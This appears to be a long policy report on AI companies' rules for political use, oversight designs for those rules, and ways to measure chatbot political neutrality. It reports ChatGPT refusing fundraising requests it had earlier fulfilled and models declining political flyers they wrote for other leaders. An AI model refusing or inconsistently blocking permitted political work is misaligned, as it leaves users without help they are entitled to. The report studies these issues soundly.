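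The experiment is weaker evidence about a congressional race between an incumbent and a challenger. Almost every American already had an opinion of Trump and Biden in September 2020. A little-known challenger has more to gain from being seen, and the researchers warn that ads may work better in races where opinions are less settled.

### Deciding what is political

Under a category ban, a company doesn't have to judge whether a message is true, but it still has to judge whether the message is political. The U.S. Supreme Court faced this problem in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018). Minnesota prohibited voters from wearing any "political badge, political button, or other political insignia" at a polling place. Andrew Cilek had tried to vote wearing a "Don't Tread on Me" shirt and a button reading "Please I.D. Me".

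The Court agreed that a state may keep campaigning out of polling places, but it struck down the ban by seven votes to two because Minnesota had given election workers no workable way to tell what was political. The state's lawyer had said that a shirt printed with the Second Amendment, on the right to bear arms, would break the rule, while one printed with the First Amendment would not.

*Mansky* binds only governments, so OpenAI may define "political" loosely. A legislature that wrote OpenAI's bans into law would need a better definition. Even in a company policy, a vague category brings back some of the judgement that the ban was supposed to avoid. OpenAI excludes ads about taxes, climate policy and immigration enforcement from ChatGPT, so a group campaigning for or against deportations can't advertise there, but a licensed lawyer may advertise help with an immigration case. This resembles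 Warren's complaint about the oil company, because a ban on political ads still leaves commercial advertisers free to speak on subjects that others regard as political.

Large companies can misjudge which ads are political, as Facebook did before the 2018 midterms. *Software-Supported Audits of Decision-Making Systems* (2021) describes a test in which seven people submitted 477 ads unrelated to elections to Facebook and Google. Google accepted all 239 of its ads. Facebook rejected 10 of 238 under its election rules, and nine of the ten were for parks or parades.

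*An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement* (Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues, 2022), a much larger study, found errors in both directions. The researchers collected 33.8 million ads from 215,030 pages that had run political ads between July 2020 and early 2021. Facebook relied on advertisers to declare their political ads, so the researchers focused on undeclared ads. Facebook flagged about 72,700 of these as political after they began running. The researchers judged that 55% of the flagged ads from American advertisers were not political, and assumed the same rate elsewhere. Facebook also missed 116,963 undeclared ads from plainly political pages, 61% more than it flagged.

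These figures cover only the difficult cases. Most advertisers declared their ads properly, and the researchers could not see ads that Facebook stopped before they ran. Facebook did best in the United States, where it missed under 1% of ads from clearly political pages. But its mistakes mattered most when enforcing a ban. More than 70,000 political ads ran despite the 2020 pause, according to the public radio station WXPR (2021). Campaigns could often keep advertising if they didn't declare their ads, while those that did had to stop.

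AI companies have an even harder boundary to enforce, because they have to recognise a political *request*. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-examined ten test prompts that other researchers had written as examples of forbidden political activity. Those researchers had concluded that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could be tricked into breaking OpenAI's political rule more than 80% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering only one of the ten prompts would clearly have violated the policy. Seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable.

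OpenAI has had similar trouble with real customers. It objected when FiscalNote, a Washington company, linked ChatGPT to a service that sends mass messages to elected officials, according to Semafor's *OpenAI shut down DC company's pitch to apply ChatGPT to politics*. It did not object to a related FiscalNote product that used ChatGPT to coach advocacy groups on their email campaigns. In 2023 Kim Malfacini, who helped write OpenAI's rules, told the New York Times that campaigns could use its tools and that only "scaled use" was the problem. A customer quoted that interview on OpenAI's forum, in *Clarification regarding political/electoral use of GPT products*, and pointed out that another OpenAI policy still seemed to forbid all political content.

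ChatGPT's answers have been as inconsistent as the policies. In July and August 2026, the Post asked it for fundraising texts aimed at mothers on behalf of a female veteran running for office, and it wrote several. Around the start of September, it refused the same prompt. According to Slashdot, it also wrote a fundraising email for a named candidate, then declined the identical request later that day. Such inconsistent enforcement favors campaigns that keep trying over those that accept the first refusal.

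### Which campaigns use AI

A ban on AI-written messages most burdens the campaigns that would otherwise send them. In *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) tried to identify those campaigns. They collected websites, emails and X posts from the campaigns of 12,977 candidates for offices from mayor to US senator between 2023 and 2025, and ran the text and images through AI detectors. The detectors flagged 7.6% of the text samples and 6.1% of the images.

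Each campaign then received a score from 0, for no AI content, to 1, for nothing else. The researchers compared groups of candidates while holding the other factors constant:

| Comparison | Difference in AI score |
|---|---|
| Incumbents against challengers | 20% lower |
| Republicans against Democrats | 5.3% higher |
| Campaigns with $237,907 against campaigns with $19,581 | 3.8% higher |

The two sums are the 75th and 25th percentiles of campaign funding in the sample. All these differences are small in absolute terms. The largest, between incumbents and challengers, is 0.014 on the scale from 0 to 1.

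The incumbency result supports the critics of bans, since challengers would lose slightly more of their output than incumbents. The money result complicates their case, because poorer campaigns did not use more AI than richer ones. But the score measures only how much of a campaign's material came from AI. A poor campaign may still need the tools more, because a rich one can pay a writer if it loses them and a poor one may have to send nothing.

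The measurements have gaps. Detectors can miss AI text that a person has edited, and the image detector agreed with earlier labels on only 78% of a test sample, mostly because it missed AI images. The study also left out text messages and phone calls, which OpenAI's ban covers. Campaigns rarely disclose their use of AI. Gueorguieva and colleagues found one website that disclosed AI content, and no disclosure in 505 posts with images that the detector had flagged.

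Their data also end before the 2026 campaign, in which the gap between the parties may have grown. In April, Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reported that Republicans were using AI more than Democrats were, and that their Senate committee was using it to make ads, analyse data and look for small donors. By October, campaigns had spent $137 million on AI-made ads, up from almost nothing in the previous cycle, according to Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026).

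If Republicans do rely on AI more, OpenAI's ban hinders them more than it does Democrats. Even if OpenAI enforced it fairly, the ban could look biased, especially if the company tightened it after one party had built its campaign around the tool.

### The two candidates' emails in hours and dollars

Illustrative figures for the incumbent and the challenger can show how much a neutral ban might matter. The candidates' budgets are the two funding levels from Gueorguieva and colleagues' study. Because the study includes state races, these budgets are far smaller than those of many real campaigns for Congress.

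Suppose a staff member earning $25 an hour needs three minutes to adapt and check one email. Tailoring 5,000 emails then takes 250 hours and costs $6,250. With AI, the same person might spend ten hours writing instructions and checking samples, at a cost of $250, and the campaign might pay another $50 for the model.

| | Incumbent | Challenger |
|---|---|---|
| Total funds | $237,907 | $19,581 |
| Share needed for 5,000 emails by hand ($6,250) | 2.6% | 32% |
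| Share needed for 5,000 emails with AI ($300) | 0.1% | 1.5% |

In this example, both candidates can easily afford the emails without a ban. If every AI company banned them, the incumbent would pay the extra $5,950 and send them anyway. The challenger would have to spend almost a third of the campaign's money to do the same, and would probably send everyone the same message instead.

The result changes if the incumbent has a bigger database. Suppose the incumbent has 50,000 addresses and the challenger 5,000, and that neither will spend more than a tenth of its funds on email. With AI, both can write to everyone on their lists, so the incumbent reaches 45,000 more voters. If staff write the emails by hand at $1.25 each, the incumbent can afford about 19,000 and the challenger about 1,570. The incumbent's lead is then smaller, at roughly 17,500 voters, but the ratio between the two is larger,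 at about 12 to 1 instead of 10 to 1.

The ban has helped the challenger if each tailored email wins about the same number of votes, because the gap in the number of voters each candidate reaches then matters more than the ratio. It has hurt the challenger if a candidate gains most from the first few thousand contacts, because those make the name familiar. OpenAI can't know in advance which is true in a given district, so it can't honestly promise that its ban is neutral in effect.

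### What defenders of a ban can answer

Defenders can point out that OpenAI's ban still lets the challenger get plenty of cheap help with speeches and office work. If that saved 20 hours a week over the last 12 weeks of the campaign, it would be worth $6,000 at the same wage, about as much as the AI saves on the emails. The incumbent gets this help too, but a campaign with almost no staff may need it more.

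They can also say that the inequality comes from money, not from the ban. An incumbent with twelve times the funds can buy more of everything, and most people would not ask a printer or a phone company to make up the difference. This is a fair reply to the charge of partisan bias, but it doesn't address whether the rule makes the election less equal than it would be without it.

A third reply is that mass emailing is an arms race. If both candidates send 5,000 tailored emails, neither may gain much on the other, and voters have to deal with 10,000 messages. A ban could prevent this, but only if it applied to all AI companies. At present, a campaign can switch to one that allows the emails.

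Many campaigns keep using OpenAI's tools instead of switching. Thirty-nine congressional candidates reported paying for OpenAI subscriptions this cycle, and two of them said in official filings that they used them for advertising, which OpenAI forbids. Eric Wilson, a Republican digital strategist, told the Post that campaigns mostly use AI to write emails, ads and scripts but won't admit it. Wilson also thinks OpenAI's line is arbitrary, because a campaign may use ChatGPT to develop a policy on early childhood education but not to write a social media post promoting it.

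OpenAI's ban on political ads inside ChatGPT is easier to defend. A paid message beside an answer about the same race could make voters doubt the answer, even if the advertiser had no influence over it. Candidates also lose less, since they can advertise on other sites, at least in the United States. But the ban is broader than it needs to be. OpenAI could accept reminders of registration deadlines from government bodies such as election offices, since these favour no candidate and OpenAI could run them without judging any political argument.

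### Banning scale or banning deception

Anthropic and Google mostly restrict deceptive political uses, whereas OpenAI bans mass campaign messages even when they are truthful. These rules address different dangers. A limit on scale alone would not stop a single fake recording of the incumbent admitting to taking bribes, which could do more harm than 5,000 honest emails, so OpenAI also prohibits deceptive synthetic media. Under a ban on deception alone, a campaign could still truthfully stress tax cuts to one voter and hospital spending to another, until nobody can see the programme as a whole.

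Deception rules require the company to decide who is lying, the drawback that led Facebook to exempt politicians from fact-checking. Limiting the rules to facts about the sender avoids much of this problem. A company can check whether a campaign has hidden its sponsor, invented a supporter or passed off a chatbot as a volunteer without taking a position on policy. Judging whether a challenger has misrepresented the incumbent's voting record is much more political, and a company that wants to stay out of such disputes could leave that to opponents, journalists and the courts.

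State laws on AI in elections mostly aim at deception too. Gueorguieva and colleagues found no overall link between these laws and the amount of AI content candidates produced. Federal candidates in states with such laws used somewhat less, though the researchers caution that the laws may not be the cause. The lack of an overall link is roughly what one would expect, since a law against deceptive content still lets a campaign produce as much honest AI content as it likes.

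With a sender-based rule in place, the remaining argument for a ban on scale is that even honest, personalised persuasion is dangerous in large quantities. If it changes many votes, OpenAI has a serious reason to refuse to write the emails, but a challenger who obeys the ban also loses more to an incumbent who uses another supplier. If it changes very few, the ban does little to protect voters and mainly inconveniences the campaigns that obey it.

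## The case for independent oversight of company rules

Only OpenAI knows how many campaigns it has refused under its ban on mass campaign messages, which accounts it has suspended, and whether it treated Republicans and Democrats who did the same thing equally. Supporters of independent oversight would let the company keep writing the rule, as long as outsiders can see it, test how the company applies it and contest particular decisions.

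Unlike a balance duty, independent oversight doesn't require a legal definition of political fairness. It also deals directly with the appearance of bias. If OpenAI suspends a challenger's account three weeks before an election, the challenger has little reason to believe the company's assurance that it would have suspended the incumbent too. That assurance would be more convincing from a reviewer who had seen both candidates' files and had no stake in the answer.

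The proposals range from a public list of rule changes to a government commission:

| Design | Who appoints and pays | What overseers can see | What they can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published rules and change log | The company | The rules, but not enforcement | Nothing |
| Freeze before an election | The company, or a legislature | Changes to the rules | A delay |
| Appeals | The company, or an outside body | The file on one case | Reversal, if the company has agreed to it |
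| Wall between policy staff and lobbyists | The company | Internal messages, if someone audits them | Nothing from outside |
| Appointed board | A trust that the company funds | What the company hands over | Rulings on single cases and replies to advice |
| Cross-party panel | Usually the company | What the company agrees to show | Usually nothing |
| EU audits and researcher access | The company pays auditors; regulators approve researchers | Internal systems and data | Data and written replies, backed by fines |
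| Public commission | Elected politicians; taxpayers | Documents and testimony | Penalties, by settlement or in court |

### Published rules and a log of changes

A change log is the easiest of these to provide. It would list every change to a usage policy or to the political part of the behaviour rules, with the old wording, the new wording and the reason. OpenAI already keeps something similar for its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, and xAI publishes Grok's instructions. A log for usage policies would have made it easier to notice when Anthropic dropped its ban on voter targeting, or when OpenAI explained in its help centre that "political campaigning" had a much narrower meaning than it seemed to.

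Published wording helps only if the company's own reviewers use it. In 2025 the Oversight Board, a group of outside experts that Meta set up to review its decisions about posts, found that Meta's internal criteria for recognising hate groups' symbols were much broader than its public explanation. The Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, a report on its first five years, adds that Meta only began telling users in 2024 which specific rule they had allegedly broken. An AI company could also have a short public rule and a long private guide to applying it, so a useful log would cover both.

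Even a complete log of rules wouldn't show whether a company enforced them evenly. To show that, the company would have to publish how many political customers it had warned, suspended and restored, and the party of each registered campaign among them. The European Union already requires online platforms to give reasons when they remove a post or suspend a user, and to file those reasons in a public database, but the entries don't record anyone's party.

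### Freezing the rules before a vote

American election law offers a precedent for freezing rules before an election. Since 1993, states have had to finish any systematic purge of their voter rolls at least 90 days before a federal election, so that officials have time to correct mistakes. An AI company could promise not to change its political rules during those 90 days.

In 2026 such a freeze would have begun on August 5. ChatGPT began refusing some fundraising texts after that date, and OpenAI revised its election statement two weeks before the vote. Anthropic's new policy came closer to complying with a freeze, since it took effect only after the election. Bernard's June comparison of the companies' election plans mentions no promise of a freeze.

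A rigid freeze on changes before an election could do harm. In August 2024, election officials complained that Grok was giving voters false ballot deadlines, and such a freeze could have kept xAI from fixing the problem until November. A sensible rule would allow urgent corrections if the company immediately announced and explained each one.

New models are a harder problem, because replacing one can change thousands of political answers even if no written rule changes. Companies are unlikely to stop releasing models for three months every two years, but they could agree to repeat their political tests before replacing a model and publish both sets of results.

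### Appeals that finish before election day

OpenAI lets suspended customers appeal but decides the appeals itself. An outside reviewer would be more credible, but its decisions would have to come in time to matter.

Meta's suspension of an Instagram account on October 17, 2026 is an example of the timing problem. No Kings, a movement opposed to President Trump, was holding thousands of events that day to encourage early voting. Meta took the group's account offline at about 1:30 p.m. and restored it about 90 minutes later, but the group could not post until after 5 p.m., according to *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest* (Legum, 2026). A Meta spokesman apologised for an automated error and blamed very frequent posting. After No Kings replied that it had posted only a handful of times in the previous day, the spokesman said instead that Meta's security systems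 had detected a Claude-based tool reading profiles and posts in rapid bursts.

Someone with access to Meta's logs could have checked both explanations. Legum places the suspension in a series of errors affecting Trump's critics, including restrictions on the accounts of Brazil's president, Lula, during his re-election campaign. That series is a good reason to investigate, but it can't establish bias without a count of errors against the other side. Meta has also made mistakes in the opposite direction. The Oversight Board's *Derogatory Image of Candidates for U.S. Elections* (2024) criticised the removal of a satirical picture of the Democratic ticket, Kamala Harris and Tim Walz, shortly before that year's election.

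An AI company could promise that, in the last month before an election, a person who had no part in suspending a campaign's account will decide its appeal within 24 hours, and that a quick outside review will follow. This process would work less well for refusals, because a model may refuse thousands of political requests a day and most users will rephrase theirs. An outside reviewer could instead examine a sample of refusals, with the users' consent or with their names removed.

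European law also lets social media users take a dispute to a certified outside body, though its decision doesn't bind the platform.

### Separating policy staff from lobbyists

An appeal comes after a decision, whereas separating a company's rule-making and enforcement from its lobbying is supposed to keep political favours out of the decision itself. The people who write and enforce political rules would not report to the people who lobby politicians, and lobbyists could not intervene in individual cases.

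Facebook's experience in India illustrates the worry that business interests can influence how a company enforces its rules. In August 2020 the Wall Street Journal reported that Ankhi Das, Facebook's top public policy executive there, had opposed applying its hate speech rules to T. Raja Singh, a politician from the governing party. Das's job included lobbying the government, and she had told staff that punishing the party's politicians would damage Facebook's business. Facebook said her view was only one factor, and it banned Singh the following month.

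The Oversight Board later examined cross-check, a programme that gave prominent users' posts extra review before Meta could remove them. Meta admitted that "a lack of governance" had let some of those users escape enforcement. The Board made 32 recommendations, including that teams independent of Meta's public policy staff choose which politicians and other public figures receive the extra review.

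Wall Street banks have tried the same remedy, with regulators enforcing it. In 2003, ten investment banks paid about $1.4 billion to settle charges that their analysts had praised companies to win banking business. The settlement barred bankers from influencing analysts' pay, and regulators could check whether the banks complied. A wall between an AI company's lobbyists and its enforcement team would need a similar check, because a candidate cannot know whether a lobbyist called the team.

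### Meta's Oversight Board

The Oversight Board has the longest record of any outside body reviewing a technology company's speech rules. It took its first cases in October 2020 and has 21 members from around the world. Facebook, now Meta, chose the first co-chairs and worked with them to select the other early members. Members serve fixed terms, and Meta funds the board through an irrevocable trust, so the company can't take money back if it dislikes a ruling.

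Meta has agreed to obey the Board's decisions on whether particular posts stay up. It does not have to follow the Board's broader recommendations, but it must respond to them publicly within 60 days. In 2026 the Board began a trial of reviewing decisions about whole accounts, which may matter more to a campaign than decisions about single posts.

The Oversight Board's best-known case concerned Facebook's suspension of Trump on January 7, 2021, after the attack on the Capitol. On May 5 the Board agreed that he had broken the rules but found that they did not allow an "indefinite" suspension. The company replaced it with a two-year one. The Board had made the company give a politician a definite penalty under a published rule, but its decision had taken four months, longer than most general-election campaigns.

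Speed and cost remain weaknesses of independent oversight. Meta's Oversight Board had published just over 200 decisions in a little more than five years, from millions of requests, and had received more than $280 million, according to Engadget's *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet*. Some of that money paid for policy work, so dividing the total by the number of decisions would overstate the cost of each. A campaign could not rely on such a body for a quick answer, because even the Board's expedited cases may take 30 days.

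The Oversight Board says Meta has implemented 75% of its more than 300 recommendations, but this count is generous. The Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* gives a similar figure, 74%, which includes recommendations still in progress and those Meta described as work it already did. In an appendix to its report on the second half of 2025, Meta listed 89 recommendations and classed 21 as complete, 49 as in progress and 17 as long-term.

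One recommendation about elections shows how much of a request can go unmet even when it is counted as "implemented". In January 2023 Meta left up a video in which a Brazilian general urged people to besiege Congress, and removed it more than two weeks later, after rioters had stormed the building. Meta then told the Oversight Board (2024) that it had no data on how common particular election claims were on its platforms. The Board asked Meta to create a way to measure its election work and to publish the results. Meta confirmed in June 2025 that it had created an eight-part framework. But in October 2026, after the No Kings suspension, the Oversight Board (2026) complained that Meta still published no figures for judging how well its election enforcement worked.

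Other recommendations changed what people could say. After Meta accepted that Iranian protesters who wrote "marg bar Khamenei" generally meant "down with Khamenei", Instagram posts with the phrase rose by 29% across the same accounts and groups. Meta also cut the time needed to clear most cross-check reviews by 96%. These are before-and-after comparisons, so the Board may not be responsible for all of the change, but the changes are hard to dismiss as public relations.

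Engadget reported in April 2026 that some AI companies had privately signalled interest in working with the Board. But the Board would need Meta's consent to change its governing documents, and Meta had not given it. Funding is another constraint. Board co-chair Carozza announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board with Additional Funding* that Meta would pay for the Board through 2028. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reports that support may end after that.

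An AI company could create its own oversight board instead. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026) recommend irrevocable funding, staggered terms and published reasons. Both belong to the Oversight Board and have an interest in its model, but they make a fair criticism of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose appointees hold a majority of the company's board of directors. The trust's governing agreement isn't public, its trustees serve one-year terms, and shareholders can override it in ways outsiders hardly understand. It also wasn't designed to hear a complaint from a political campaign whose account was suspended.

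### Reviewers from opposing sides

A cross-party panel would bring together people whom Republicans trust and people whom Democrats trust, and show them the same evidence. Facebook came close to this between 2018 and 2020 but ran two separate reviews. Jon Kyl, a former Republican senator, led a review of conservatives' complaints. His team interviewed about 133 people and organisations and published a short summary of their concerns in 2019. Laura Murphy, a civil rights advocate, led the other review. Her final report in 2020 criticised Facebook for leaving up posts by Trump that she thought discouraged voting.

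Both reviews led to changes. After Kyl's, Facebook relaxed an advertising rule against pictures of medical tubes, which had affected anti-abortion groups. But neither review measured whether Facebook treated similar posts from the two sides alike, and each gave one side's critics new reasons to complain. Members of a joint panel would at least have had to argue over the same cases. They should be able to publish dissents, since voters would learn more from a disagreement with reasons than from a vague compromise.

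Anthropic's free-expression review is the nearest equivalent at an AI company. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it was working with three outside groups to examine how its models handle free expression, including political conversations. The groups are the Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University; the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology policy group in Washington; and the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on giving the public a say in how AI develops.

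The partners are a sensible choice, though none is an obvious Democratic counterpart to the Foundation for American Innovation. Two directors of the Future of Free Speech, Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt, had criticised the White House in October 2025 for pressing AI companies to adopt its idea of acceptable viewpoints. This shows some independence from the government, but Anthropic agreed with them on that question.

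Anthropic gave no deadline for the review in its announcement, and did not specify who was paying, what the reviewers could see or whether they could publish without its approval. As of early December, more than seven months later, neither Anthropic nor its partners appear to have published results. The review may still be valuable, but voters had no results from it before the midterms.

### Audits and data access in Europe

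The EU's Digital Services Act makes access a legal requirement. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess the risks their services pose to elections and public debate, among other things, and pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor can't have done related consulting for the company in the previous twelve months, and its fee can't depend on the result. If the auditor finds problems, the company has a month to explain what it will do about them.

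Since October 2025, researchers have also been able to apply for a company's internal data. A national regulator checks that they are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and need the data to study a risk in the EU. The company can object that the request would expose trade secrets, but the regulator decides.

The European Commission, which enforces these duties on the largest services, can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. In December 2025, two years after opening its case, it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Meta avoided a fine in November 2026 by agreeing to let users report illegal content in two clicks, according to *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission had opened that case in April 2024. The threat of a fine evidently works, but too slowly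 to fix a problem during the election campaign in which it arises.

Congress could copy the Act's data access rules without copying the rest of it. The existing rules would help American voters only indirectly, because a study of how ChatGPT describes German parties would not reveal much about how it treats Republicans. How far the Act covers a chatbot also depends on whether the Commission treats it as a search engine or as part of a platform, such as Grok on X.

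### A commission with an even split

The United States already has a public body designed so that neither party can use it against the other. Congress created the Federal Election Commission (FEC) in 1974 to enforce campaign finance law. The president nominates its six members and the Senate confirms them. No more than three may belong to one party, and it takes four votes to open an investigation or impose a penalty, so these actions usually need at least one vote from each party.

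This protects candidates from partisan prosecution, but it also makes inaction easy. Ann Ravel, a Democratic commissioner, calculated in *Dysfunction and Deadlock* (2017) that the share of enforcement votes ending in a tie rose from about 3% in 2006 to about 30% in 2016. Republican commissioners have replied that many ties reflect honest disagreement about how far the law reaches, and that doubtful cases should not go forward. Whatever the reason for a tie, someone who files a complaint may never learn whether the conduct they reported was legal.

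The FEC also can't act with fewer than four members. It lacked a quorum for most of the period between September 2019 and December 2020, which included a presidential election, and lost it again in May 2025.

The FEC's one major decision on AI was also slow. In July 2023 the advocacy group Public Citizen asked it to clarify that a ban on candidates fraudulently impersonating their opponents covers AI fakes. Fourteen months later, less than two months before the presidential election, the FEC declined to write a new rule and said that the existing law applied whatever technology a candidate used.

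A similar commission for AI companies' political rules would probably tie most often on the most important cases, such as whether a suspension was partisan, and the company's decision would then stand. Congress could make ties more useful by requiring the commission to publish the evidence and both sides' reasons whenever it split. It could also give the commission duties that need little political judgement, such as keeping the change logs and checking that companies meet their deadlines for appeals.

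### Inspectors inside the companies

Outsiders can learn a lot from a model's answers, but not why it gives them. In March 2026 the Oversight Board put seven kinds of political request to ten models from six companies. On average, the models refused 14% of requests for flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders in countries with broad free speech, and 34% of such requests about countries that restrict it. Some models' responses stated a policy against criticising named leaders, but the same models then wrote the same flyer about Trump or King Charles. According to the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, the test could not establish whether the training data, a deliberate restriction or something else caused these results.

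Independent overseers could examine a company's political speech rules from inside the company, and AI safety offers a recent model for this access. By mid-September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had both said they would welcome outside evaluators inside their companies with employee-like access, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). That month more than 200 people signed a letter setting minimum conditions for the arrangement. They wanted those conditions to become standard and enforceable, according to Pielemeier's *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (2026).

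Anthropic accepted embedded assessors in October and OpenAI in November. Their remit covers safety but not political conduct. The same access would let a political reviewer read the instructions for grading a model's political answers, compare the files of suspended campaigns and ask staff why a rule had changed. The reviewer would not need to read voters' private conversations.

Redactions would be the weak point of such oversight, because a company could argue that publishing details of its political training would help its competitors. Any agreement should therefore let the reviewer state publicly when a redaction has weakened a conclusion.

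### Whether oversight without sanctions is decoration

Sceptics think most of these arrangements let a company look accountable while doing as it likes. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, a law review article, points out that the Board's rulings "technically bind no one" and that it exists only as long as Meta wants it to. In January 2025 Meta ended fact-checking in the United States and relaxed its hate speech rules without consulting the Board. The Board responded in April with 17 recommendations, according to The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025), but it could not undo the changes.

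The objection is right about decisions of that size. A company will accept an overseer's advice on Iranian slogans more readily than on a policy its chief executive has personally chosen. But oversight of smaller decisions is still worthwhile. Those are the decisions that matter to the challenger with a suspended account, and Meta has kept its promise to obey the Board's rulings on individual posts.

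A voluntary promise can also acquire legal force. If OpenAI told its campaign customers that it would obey an outside appeals panel and then ignored a ruling, they might sue for breach of contract. The Federal Trade Commission could also treat the promise as deceptive if OpenAI had never meant to keep it.

Where promises aren't enough, a legislature could punish a company for obstructing oversight while leaving its political judgements alone. It could fine a company for failing to log a rule change, shutting out an approved researcher or missing the deadline for deciding an appeal. American courts would still review these requirements, though *Moody v. NetChoice* suggests a less demanding test for laws that make platforms explain their decisions than for laws that override those decisions.

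The timing of a fine would matter more than its size. A €120 million penalty two years after the election would not help a challenger who lost an account in mid-October, but a smaller penalty for each day an appeal was overdue might get the account reviewed while people were still voting.

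## Can political neutrality be defined and measured?

A regulator, a federal buyer or an outside reviewer can hold an AI company to political neutrality only if someone can tell whether its chatbot is neutral. Published tests have produced conflicting results. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that fewer than one in 10,000 ChatGPT answers showed any sign of political bias. The following June, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) reported on a Washington Post test in which the model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments in response to nearly every question. The two tests used different questions and probably different versions of the model, but their designers also had different ideas of what a neutral answer is.

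### Four standards and one disputed election

People who call a chatbot neutral may have any of four standards in mind. *Equal treatment* means, for example, that a model writes equally good speeches for Democrats and Republicans who make matching requests. *Approval from both sides* means that Democrats and Republicans both consider the same answer fair. *Accuracy* means getting the facts right, whichever party they help. *Refusing to take sides* means that the model gives no view of its own or declines the question.

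These standards conflict over the 2020 presidential election. Polls have repeatedly found that most Republicans doubt Joe Biden won legitimately, while nearly all Democrats accept that he did. The evidence clearly supports Biden's win. Donald Trump and his allies lost about 60 lawsuits, Georgia counted its ballots by hand and confirmed Biden's win there, and a review that Republican state senators commissioned in Arizona's largest county found slightly more votes for Biden than the official count had.

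Suppose a voter asks whether Trump lost the 2020 election because of fraud. The accurate answer is no, and many Republicans would call it unfair. If the model declines to answer, it offends fewer people but doesn't correct a misinformed voter. Treating both sides equally is no easier. If a user requests one essay arguing that fraud decided the election and another arguing that it didn't, the model can match their length and style, but it can't match their evidence without inventing some. Accurate answers can disappoint Democrats too. They have been more likely than Republicans to oppose nuclear power, which has caused far fewer deaths than coal per unit of electricity.

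*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes a measurable rule based on approval from both sides, called *maximum equal approval*. Researchers would show an answer to people on each side of a dispute and ask whether it fairly includes their perspective. The best answer is the one with the highest level of approval shared by all sides. In a hypothetical case, 85% of Democrats but only 35% of Republicans approve of an answer stating that fraud did not decide the 2020 election, while 55% of each party approve of one that leaves the matter open. The rule selects the vaguer answer, although it is less accurate.

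Stray's wording limits this problem, because people can feel that an answer includes their view without agreeing with its conclusion. A good answer could give many Republicans' reasons for distrusting the count, such as late changes to postal voting rules, and still report what the courts and recounts found. Stray also rejects training a model to leave everyone's opinions unchanged. Such a model would have to hide good arguments, or even lie.

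A company can reduce the conflicts by using different standards for different kinds of request. Accuracy should come first for factual questions, because the voter wants the answer. Equal treatment suits tasks such as writing speeches, and approval from both sides suits disputes about values, such as how much to spend on defence. But many political questions combine facts and values. For example, a question about how tariffs have affected the country is partly about prices, which economists can measure, and partly about what the voter cares about.

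### Why complete neutrality is out of reach

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that no AI system can be completely neutral. Their philosophical reasons are that a moderate position is still a political one, and that saying nothing favours whichever side is already stronger. They also argue that nobody can fully verify neutrality, because the consequences of an answer are uncertain and the developers' intentions are hidden.

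The other part is technical. People choose a model's training data and judge its answers during training, and their biases can affect its behavior. Models also generate text partly by chance, so one that is neutral on average will still give some slanted answers.

These arguments are much stronger against some claims of neutrality than others. They give good reason to doubt that any answer about abortion can be neutral. But they do little to justify a model writing a vivid speech for one candidate and a dull one for the rival, because anyone can compare the speeches without first deciding where the centre of American politics is.

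Fisher and colleagues don't recommend giving up. Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, they treat neutrality as a matter of degree and propose eight ways to approximate it. They rate each one on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and users' control over what they see:

| Approximation | What it involves | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines the request | Usefulness, user control |
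| Avoidance | The model gives related information without answering | Clarity, user control |
| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable views | Safety, clarity |
| Output transparency | A label tells the user that an answer is slanted | Safety, fairness |
| Uniform neutrality | Different users get much the same answer | User control |
| Reflective neutrality | Each user gets a model that shares their politics | Safety, fairness |
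| System transparency | Users learn about the model's overall slant | Safety, fairness |
| Neutrality through diversity | The models on offer have different slants | Safety, clarity |

Reasonable pluralism comes closest to what people usually mean by balance, but someone has to decide which views are reasonable. If a model gives a weak claim the same space as a strong one, it can make the weak claim seem more credible than it is. Even a plain fact can seem partisan. If a voter asks how much of a budget should go to schools and the chatbot replies with the current share, the voter may take that as an endorsement.

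Uniform neutrality has the fewest drawbacks in this scheme. Fisher and colleagues write it as M(x | K) ≈ M(x | L), meaning that model M gives about the same answer to question x whether it has user information K or L. It is also easier to test than most of the others, because researchers can vary the user information and compare the answers. Neutrality through diversity depends on the whole market, so no single company can promise it. It resembles the argument for leaving political rules to competing companies.

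### How Anthropic scores matching requests

Anthropic's main test uses paired prompts to measure equal treatment, a method that the Department of Energy's contract clause also calls for. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs covering 150 topics, mostly from American politics. The prompts include requests for persuasive essays, funny stories, analysis and the research behind a position.

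According to *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, Anthropic's technical notes for the test, the model answers both requests in a pair, and a grader compares the two answers. The grader is another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the original version. It considers, for example, evidence and persuasiveness in arguments, and originality and execution in stories. It can judge that answer A is better, that answer B is better, or that the two are similarly helpful. If it gives "similarly helpful" a probability above 50%, the pair counts as even-handed. The final score is the percentage of even-handed pairs.

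The grader also rates each answer from 1 to 5 for how much it hedges or acknowledges opposing arguments, and separately rates how far it refuses the request. Anthropic reports these results alongside the main score.

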